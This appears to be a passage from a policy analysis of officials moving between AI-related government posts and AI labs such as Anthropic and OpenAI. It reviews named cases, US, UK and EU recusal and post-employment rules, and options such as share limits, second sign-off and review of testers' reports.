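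ACOBA's conditions on contact with the government were almost the same in practice for Booth-Smith and Sunak, though Booth-Smith's was worded more strictly. ACOBA barred him from any engagement with the government on Anthropic's behalf for two years, though he could respond if the government approached him, while Sunak only had to avoid initiating engagement. Booth-Smith also couldn't use contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win business for Anthropic, a restriction that suits someone whose new job was to build relationships across Europe.

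### Matt Clifford's advice and his job at ARIA

Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, held several public posts before he joined Anthropic, and two of them raise different questions. He advised two prime ministers on AI between 2023 and 2025. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money, and still held that post when Anthropic announced his appointment on 2 September 2026.

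Anthropic hired him as managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes him explaining that people everywhere want "real agency" over how AI affects their societies, and that Anthropic takes this seriously. He planned to keep the ARIA post and step back from any business involving Anthropic.

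Members of Parliament objected at once. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it and how ARIA would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

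Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he didn't want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. In a reply to the campaigner Tom Darling, Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Darling relays the reply in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since MPs can pressure someone into resigning without asking him to.

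On the day of the announcement, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, sent the government six more questions. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked when Clifford had told ministers about the job, what criteria officials had used to judge the risks manageable, and whether the government would publish its assessment.

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford had to recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and from decisions about the wider AI sector that might benefit it disproportionately, which could include decisions about its rivals. He would remain chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA would agree no partnerships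 with Anthropic and would report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

McDonald didn't attach the assessment or set out its criteria. He also didn't answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough, although he had asked officials to look for ways to improve how the department handles conflicts.

The most important missing fact about the future-job incentive is when Clifford and Anthropic first discussed a job. He must have been considering one by 31 July, when officials heard of it, and they agreed the safeguards only in August. He may therefore have spent weeks or months chairing ARIA while hoping to join Anthropic, under no special restriction. McDonald's letter doesn't cover what Clifford did at ARIA during that time.

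The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, summarising Sifted's reporting, says that ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers. Anthropic says that Clifford took no part in the licence discussions and couldn't see them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an ethical wall with outside lawyers. If so, he had little chance to favour the company on the licence. Dated records of the negotiations would show whether the wall was in place when he began talking to Anthropic about a job.

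After Clifford joined Anthropic, the problem became that he was serving two organisations at once. Darling objected that an Anthropic executive would have confidential information about British start-ups that the company might want to buy, and pointed out that it had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. That is a good argument against letting one person hold both posts, but it isn't evidence that Clifford softened a decision to get the job. The Next Web points out that nobody has alleged he did anything improper.

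The older and harder question is about Clifford's advice to the government. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from what was then the technology department, lists him as the prime minister's representative to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a member of UK AISI's advisory board, and lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan from July to September 2024. A minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* page confirms that in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, an unpaid post reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down* (Hersey, 2025) reports that he left the post at the end of July 2025.

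Clifford had a lot of influence. Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted all 50 recommendations in Clifford's plan. But the plan set policy for the whole sector, and ministers could have rejected any part of it. To show that the prospect of a job influenced him, an investigator would need to find a recommendation that helped Anthropic, show that it departed from civil servants' advice, and find some sign that Clifford was already thinking of working there. There is no public evidence of any of this. He joined Anthropic more than a year after leaving the adviser's post.

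Published records show that Anthropic had access to a minister, but not what Clifford discussed with the company, if anything. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Anthropic on 6 January 2025 to discuss the plan, about four months after Clifford's review ended, according to the register. DSIT (2025) shows that Kyle also met AMD and Microsoft that day for the same stated purpose. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) describes documents, released under freedom of information law, in which Kyle and the company discussed the plan and AI's energy demands.

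The safeguards on Clifford's advisory work were mostly about investments he already had. He agreed not to make new AI investments, to stay out of public purchasing decisions, and to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty. He also had to tell the department's top civil servant in advance about any new appointment that might affect his work. This requirement might have revealed a job offer, but it would not have revealed a private hope of getting one.

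Such a register also depends on what the official chooses to declare. Democracy for Sale reported that Clifford hadn't declared an advisory role at an AI investment fund connected to the consultancy Hakluyt. He replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no advisory board meetings and given no advice on any AI company. The dispute is about an outside interest he had at the time, so it doesn't bear directly on a later job at Anthropic.

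Freedom of information requests may produce better documents. The UK government has already released Clifford's appointment letter in response to one, with some personal details removed. The drafts of the Action Plan and officials' advice on them would be much more informative, though departments can resist releasing policy advice.

### Dan Driscoll, Dean Ball and Paul Christiano

Dan Driscoll moved from government to a lab much faster than normal, judging by Clifford's advisory work. He resigned as US Army Secretary at the start of September 2026, after 18 months in the job, and OpenAI announced on 2 November that it had hired him as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Driscoll had reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and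 the scale of modernisation. That could explain why he left, but not why he chose OpenAI.

In office, Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. OpenAI sells commercial software, but so do thousands of other companies, and many people who never wanted a job in the industry have recommended the same change. A purchase from OpenAI that he personally influenced would be more relevant, but Rogelberg doesn't identify one.

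Driscoll says he joined OpenAI to help the United States and its allies "put this technology to work responsibly". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the hire as an opportunity to help other countries adopt "democratic AI". Neither statement gives the date of first contact. Only two months separated the jobs, which is a reason to ask for the date, but the talks could have begun either before or after he resigned.

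Dean Ball helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as a senior adviser at the White House science office, then worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, before joining OpenAI in July 2026. He leads a new team there called Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of advanced AI and its effects on jobs and government. The Next Web reported that he would also keep a role at the think tank.

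OpenAI says it wants Ball to "pressure-test" its thinking, and he has often criticised both AI companies and the government. That record suggests OpenAI didn't require flattery, at least from him, but it doesn't show what he expected OpenAI to want when he was drafting the plan. The plan also covered the whole sector and needed other officials' approval, so his part in it is hard to isolate. Earlier drafts with his comments would help, particularly if they showed that he had changed a passage that affected OpenAI more than its rivals.

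Ball's time at a think tank between government and OpenAI makes a direct exchange of favours for a job less likely, because a company that wanted to return a favour could have hired him sooner. It could also make such an exchange harder to spot. An investigator who checks only officials' first jobs after government would have recorded the think tank and missed OpenAI.

Of these people, Paul Christiano is most like the officials the claim most obviously concerns. At what is now CAISI, he designed and ran government tests of leading companies' models, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which oversees the company's business. He had already left CAISI, but he kept his post as a senior technical adviser in the Commerce Department.

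His recusal from government work on OpenAI deals with the most obvious conflict, but a harsh finding about an Anthropic or Google model could also help OpenAI. The full terms of the recusal might cover work on competitors' models too.

Christiano's history would make any leniency hard to interpret. He worked at OpenAI in the 2010s, once lived with Amodei, and left the body that oversees Anthropic when he joined the government in 2024. If he had been generous to either company, old friendships or shared beliefs about AI safety could explain it as well as the hope of a new position. The foundation also oversees OpenAI, so someone worried about the company could have joined the foundation's board to restrain it. No public evidence shows that he softened a test, but most of the reports that could show whether he did are not public.

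### What the records show and what is missing

The last column of the table lists the document that would most help resolve each case. Some of these documents may not exist, and several would have to come from the lab.

| Person | What the record shows | What it leaves unknown | Document that would settle most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darleen Druyun | Job talks with Boeing while she handled its business, and her admission that she agreed to too high a tanker price to please it | How much of her earlier favouritism came from Boeing's jobs for her family | Her full statement to prosecutors, already enough on the tanker deal |
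| Rishi Sunak | Sector-wide AI policies; no known decision specific to Anthropic | Whether he hoped for a technology job while in office; independent proof of when Anthropic first contacted him | Anthropic's first message to him, and the advice he received on AI policy |
| Liam Booth-Smith | One meeting with Anthropic as an observer, then an advertised job | When he first became interested in working there | His dated application, and his advice to Sunak on AI |
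| Matt Clifford, as government adviser | 50 recommendations for the whole sector, all accepted; more than a year between this post and Anthropic | Whether he expected a lab job, and whether any recommendation departed from official advice | Drafts of the Action Plan with civil servants' comments |
| Matt Clifford, as ARIA chair | Officials learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August | When job talks began, and what he did at ARIA between then and August | His first messages with Anthropic, set beside ARIA's board papers and licence records |
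| Dan Driscoll | Support for commercial software in general; about two months between the jobs | When OpenAI first contacted him, and whether he influenced any purchase from it | Any notice of job talks he gave to Army ethics officials, and the files on OpenAI purchases |
| Dean Ball | A leading part in writing a sector-wide plan, then a think tank, then OpenAI | When talks with OpenAI began, and which passages of the plan he shaped | Drafts of the plan that show who made each change |
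| Paul Christiano | Government testing of leading models, then a seat on the OpenAI foundation's board and a recusal from OpenAI work | When OpenAI first approached him, how he treated its models before then, and whether the recusal covers its rivals | The recusal agreement, and test reports with the drafts and raw results |

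## Rules meant to weaken the incentive

The US, the UK and the EU already have rules on moving from government to industry. These rules weaken the future-job incentive only if they reduce what an official expects to gain from leniency while she is still in office. A rule can do that by making the later job worth less, by taking her off decisions about the employer, or by making her more likely to be caught. Many existing rules do little of this, because they mainly limit how former officials can use their contacts.

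### US rules before an official leaves

Section 208 of the US criminal code, which Darleen Druyun broke, requires officials to step back from work involving a company once they are negotiating a job there. Federal ethics regulations require them to do so earlier, as soon as they are "seeking employment" with the company.

Under eCFR's *§ 2635.603 Definitions*, an official begins seeking employment when she writes to a company about a job, or when a company approaches her and she gives any answer other than a rejection. In one of the regulation's examples, a company tells a government auditor that it may hire another accountant, and the auditor meets the definition just by asking what the work would involve.

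An official's answer to a recruiter can count as a rejection even if it leaves open the possibility of a later job. She can go on handling the firm's business if she says "I am not talking to anyone about employment until I leave the Government," or if she says she is happy in her post but will remember the offer if she ever decides to leave. She has to stop if she says she would like to talk once her current project is over, though in all three cases she has learned that the firm may have a job for her.

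Jack Abramoff, a former lobbyist who went to prison for fraud, described influence that begins before any job negotiation. In a passage that Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* reproduces, he wrote that the best way to influence congressional staff was to suggest casually that they join his firm later. From then on, he said, "we own them". Abramoff may have exaggerated his power, and congressional staff have their own ethics rules.

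An official who has to step back must do so from "virtually any Government matter" with a direct and predictable effect on the company, according to *Post-Government Employment*, the US Geological Survey's guidance for its staff. The full regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of an FDA employee who must stop drafting a rule on drug research because she has begun talking to a drug company about a job. An adviser in talks with OpenAI would presumably have to stop drafting a rule for frontier labs. A national AI strategy is a harder case, because its effect on one company's finances is less direct.

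Recusal removes the chance to favour a lab during job talks, but it doesn't make the job less attractive, and an official who plans to apply later can still be lenient before talks begin. The penalties can also be mild. Training slides from the Office of Government Ethics describe an official who negotiated for a job with a defence contractor while discussing with agency staff how the contractor could help with an anti-submarine programme. He got a year's probation and a $15,000 fine, less than his $25,000 signing bonus.

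The STOCK Act of 2012 also requires officials who file public financial disclosures to tell an agency ethics official in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job. Most of these filers are senior officials or political appointees, so an ordinary tester usually has no such duty. She has to tell someone about her job search only if that is necessary to get her off a piece of work, and the regulation doesn't require ethics officials to tell her supervisor. A filer's notice gives investigators a date they would otherwise lack, but none is required while an official is only hoping for a job.

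The rules on purchasing are stricter. An official working on a sizeable contract must report any contact with a bidder about a job, even if she turns the job down, and the agency must release these reports on request. For contracts worth more than $10 million, the officials who ran the purchase can't accept pay from the winner for a year after that work. Unlike most US rules, this one restricts taking the job itself. It covers officials such as the head of a technical evaluation team, but probably not a CAISI tester who only supplies results to the buying agency.

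### US limits after leaving

Section 207, the law behind the payroll study, also restricts officials below the senior salary threshold. A former official who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving named parties can never try to influence the government about it on someone else's behalf. If the matter was only under her responsibility in her last year in government, the limit lasts two years. For the most senior officials, the one-year limit on lobbying their old agency becomes two years and also covers lobbying top officials elsewhere in the executive branch.

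The lifetime ban covers contracts, licences, investigations and similar matters, but not rulemaking, legislation or general policy, according to the Office of Government Ethics (2006). The Department of the Interior gives its staff the same advice. The ban would probably apply to a tester who evaluated a particular lab's model. It mostly wouldn't apply to an adviser who wrote national AI policy, so she could lobby for a lab on that policy once any cooling-off period had ended.

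Congress meant these limits partly to reduce a future employer's influence on serving officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. They can work only if the later job depends on contact with the government. A tester who joins a lab to do research can start the day after she leaves government, with full pay and a full grant of shares.

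Several presidents have added to these limits by making their appointees sign an ethics pledge. Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's pledge soon after returning to office and hadn't replaced it when the law firm Covington reviewed the rules in January 2025. No replacement appears to be in force. The Federal Trade Commission's September rule change mentions "any applicable Ethics Pledge requirements" but doesn't identify any. Recent pledges mostly lengthened the limits on lobbying, so a similar new pledge would matter more to a policy adviser than to a tester.

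### The UK since ACOBA closed

The first aim of the UK's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* is to avoid reasonable concern that a civil servant might be influenced by "the hope or expectation of future employment", whether at one firm or in a whole sector. However, the process starts only when she has a particular job she wants permission to take.

ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025, and the government split its work between two bodies, according to the official notice *ACOBA's closure* (2025). The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now advises former ministers, who must follow his advice for two years under the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*. The Civil Service Commission advises on the most senior officials and special advisers. The prime minister makes the final decision for those officials, and the top civil servant in the relevant department makes it for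 special advisers.

Departments decide applications from everyone else, which presumably includes most testers at UK AISI. The rules normally cover junior staff for a year after they leave. A tester would have to apply if she had dealt officially with the lab she wants to join in her last two years, and her department could then impose conditions or make her wait. It may pay her while she waits.

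Guidance published alongside the rules, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, adds that officials shouldn't expect to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so this may not apply to its testers. If conditions can't contain the risk, the decision-maker can tell the applicant the job is unsuitable. The guidance also treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor. This makes sense if the worry is that a company is hiring someone for their contacts, but the prospect of a lab job is still a full incentive for an engineer who left a lab for government and always hoped to go back.

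The checks are also quick. The Civil Service Commission's *Application process for senior civil servants and special advisers* sets a target of 14 working days for ordinary paid jobs. That may be long enough to list an applicant's meetings and contracts, but it is hardly long enough to find out whether she softened any of her decisions or advice.

Sanctions are weak. The Commission publishes breaches on its website and in its annual report. A minister who seriously breaches the ministerial code is expected to give up a severance payment worth three months' salary, but the government can't force repayment without a new law, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission urged the Cabinet Office to look at sanctions for breaking the appointment rules, as reported in Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions”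 for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026).

The Civil Service Commission is reviewing the rules for officials too. It has begun auditing how departments handle applications from lower grades (Markson, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*, 2026). In June it consulted the public on whether to write the rules into contracts or add sanctions, and the review is due to finish by autumn (Markson, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*, 2026). After Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic, the Business and Trade Committee asked ministers whether they would review the rules on moves to technology companies.

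### EU AI Office staff

Article 11a of the EU's Staff Regulations bars staff from handling a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, and requires them to report such an interest immediately. Job talks with a lab would be a clear example.

Under Article 16, staff must tell the Commission about any job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the Commission can attach conditions or forbid it. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, it is taken to have consented. For a year after leaving, former senior staff generally can't lobby their old colleagues on matters they were responsible for. These duties extend to temporary and contract staff, which matters for an office that hires outside specialists.

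The Commission can refuse to let an AI Office evaluator take a job at a lab after she leaves. This lowers the job's expected value to her while she is still in office, but only if she thinks a refusal is likely.

### A tester who leaves in June

Suppose that in September 2026 a tester begins hoping for a job at the lab whose models she is testing. She contacts the lab in March 2027 and leaves government in June. She is too junior to file public disclosures and has no role in purchasing. The table shows which rules would apply to her in each system.

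| Date | What happens | At CAISI | At UK AISI | At the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to February | She hopes for a job and tests the lab's models | No recusal | General duty not to let the prospect of gain influence her | General duty to report an interest that could impair her independence |
| 1 March | She writes to the lab about a job | She must stop testing its models, but can work on general guidance | The appointment rules add nothing yet | She should report the interest and stop testing its models |
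| 8 March | The lab shows interest | She must also leave guidance that would directly affect the lab | No change | No change |
| 15 March | They discuss the work | The criminal law applies; a public filer would have until 18 March to report the talks | No change | No change |
| 4 May | The lab makes an offer | Recusal continues | She must apply to her department and can't sign until it decides | She must tell the Commission, which can object |
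| 30 June | She leaves | Recusal ends | The one-year period begins | The two-year period begins |
| From 1 July | She joins the lab and receives shares | She can never lobby the government on the tests she worked on | Conditions or a wait could last until June 2028 | Conditions or a ban could last until June 2029 |

No specific rule covers the six months from September to February. The general duties in the UK and the EU formally apply, but nobody can enforce a duty to report a hope that only she knows about. If she finished a mild report on the lab in February, the American rules wouldn't require anyone to review it in March.

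The rules don't fully cover March to June either. She could probably keep testing the lab's rivals, since any benefit to her future employer would be indirect. If the lab had never answered her email, she would no longer have counted as "seeking employment" after two months and could have gone back to testing its models in May, perhaps while planning to apply again.

### Further options

The next table starts with the middle tester from the earlier pay estimate, for whom a lab job is worth an extra $3.6 million, and changes one invented assumption at a time.

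| Change | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $72,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| She can't join the lab for one of the four years | $54,000 | $40,000 | $14,000 |
| She can't join it for two of the four years | $36,000 | $40,000 | −$4,000 |
| She can't receive shares, leaving $600,000 a year in cash | $24,000 | $40,000 | −$16,000 |
| She can't receive shares, but the lab raises her cash pay to $900,000 | $48,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
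| A second tester doubles the chance of discovery to 4 per cent | $72,000 | $80,000 | −$8,000 |
| Public pay rises by $100,000, but she is leaving anyway | $72,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |

A longer ban works only if it stops officials from taking the job, because doubling the length of the limit on contact barely reduced leniency in the payroll study's simulation. The purchasing rule shows that US law can bar officials from taking such a job, at least for a year. But a lab could hold a post open until the ban ended, and the official would then lose much less than the table assumes. A ban also weakens any incentive to impress a lab with careful work, which is a drawback if the human-capital hypothesis is right.

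Limiting the shares they can accept from labs would leave officials free to change jobs while removing the part of the pay package that can grow most. A government could, for example, bar former testers for two years from accepting shares in a lab they had tested. But labs can pay cash instead, and because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, a former official could buy them with a larger salary.

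Publishing recusals takes little effort, and it would supply the date of first contact, which was missing or unverified in most recent cases. It could also discourage officials from looking for other work, because a failed application would become public. Some officials would avoid formal talks until they had left, which would hide the incentive without weakening it. Publishing the dates a year after an official leaves would make officials less reluctant to apply for other jobs, but it wouldn't make them less likely to put off formal talks.

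A recusal could also trigger a review of the official's recent work. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, credit rating agencies have had to re-examine ratings when an analyst leaves for a company she helped to rate in the previous year. A testing body could similarly have someone else reread the official's reports on the lab from the past year. In the example above, this would cover all six months that recusal misses. The review would catch a buried result more reliably than it would catch mild wording.

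Two-person sign-off raises the chance that someone notices softened wording before a report goes out, and its only burden on an honest tester is the time it takes. It fails if both people want to work at the lab, or if the second signs whatever the first wrote. Knowing the tester well is not much of a safeguard, since Druyun's colleagues saw nothing wrong with her conduct. The second signatory should preferably come from another agency, as with blind second scoring.

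Rotating testers between labs is less promising than it sounds. It would stop a tester from building a long relationship with one lab and let a manager compare how different people write about the same company. But a tester who moves between three labs has three possible employers to please. She also has to learn how each lab's systems work, and a small testing body has little expertise to spare.

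Higher public pay is a weak way to reduce leniency, though it would help agencies recruit and keep people and give them more to lose if they are caught. Even for a tester who would otherwise stay in government, a raise from $200,000 to $300,000 only cuts the yearly advantage of a $1.2 million lab job from $1 million to $900,000. Giving that raise to 50 testers would cost $5 million a year, half of CAISI's budget.

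### Whether limits would scare off experts

The main objection to tighter rules is that they would make it harder for governments to hire people who understand frontier models, which is already difficult. A Senate committee raised a similar concern in 1977, warning that overly strict limits hurt "the government's ability to attract and retain" experienced people, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar complaint when it dropped its clearance rule, but it gave no figures.

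The available estimate suggests that a longer lobbying ban would deter few people from government work. In the payroll study's simulation, extending the one-year contact limit to two years reduced the number of people willing to work in government by 0.13 per cent. The result is weak evidence about AI testers, because the model covers the wider federal workforce.

A ban on taking the job, by contrast, would lead many people to turn the government post down. With the 20 per cent chance of an offer assumed earlier, the two-year ban in the table would cut the value of a recruit's prospect from $720,000 to $360,000. Spread over three years in government, the loss equals a pay cut of $120,000 a year, about 60 per cent of the top General Schedule salary. Engineers who want to spend a couple of years in government and then return to a lab would lose the most, and they are among the people testing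 bodies most need.

The ban would also take $360,000 from this recruit's prospective earnings, whether or not she ever considered doing a lab a favour, to remove $36,000 of the incentive for each lenient act. Requiring a second signature or reviewing past reports makes leniency riskier without reducing what an honest official can earn later, so the recruitment objection hardly applies to either. Governments could try both first and reserve job bans for the few officials whose individual decisions are worth a great deal to one company, as US purchasing law already does.
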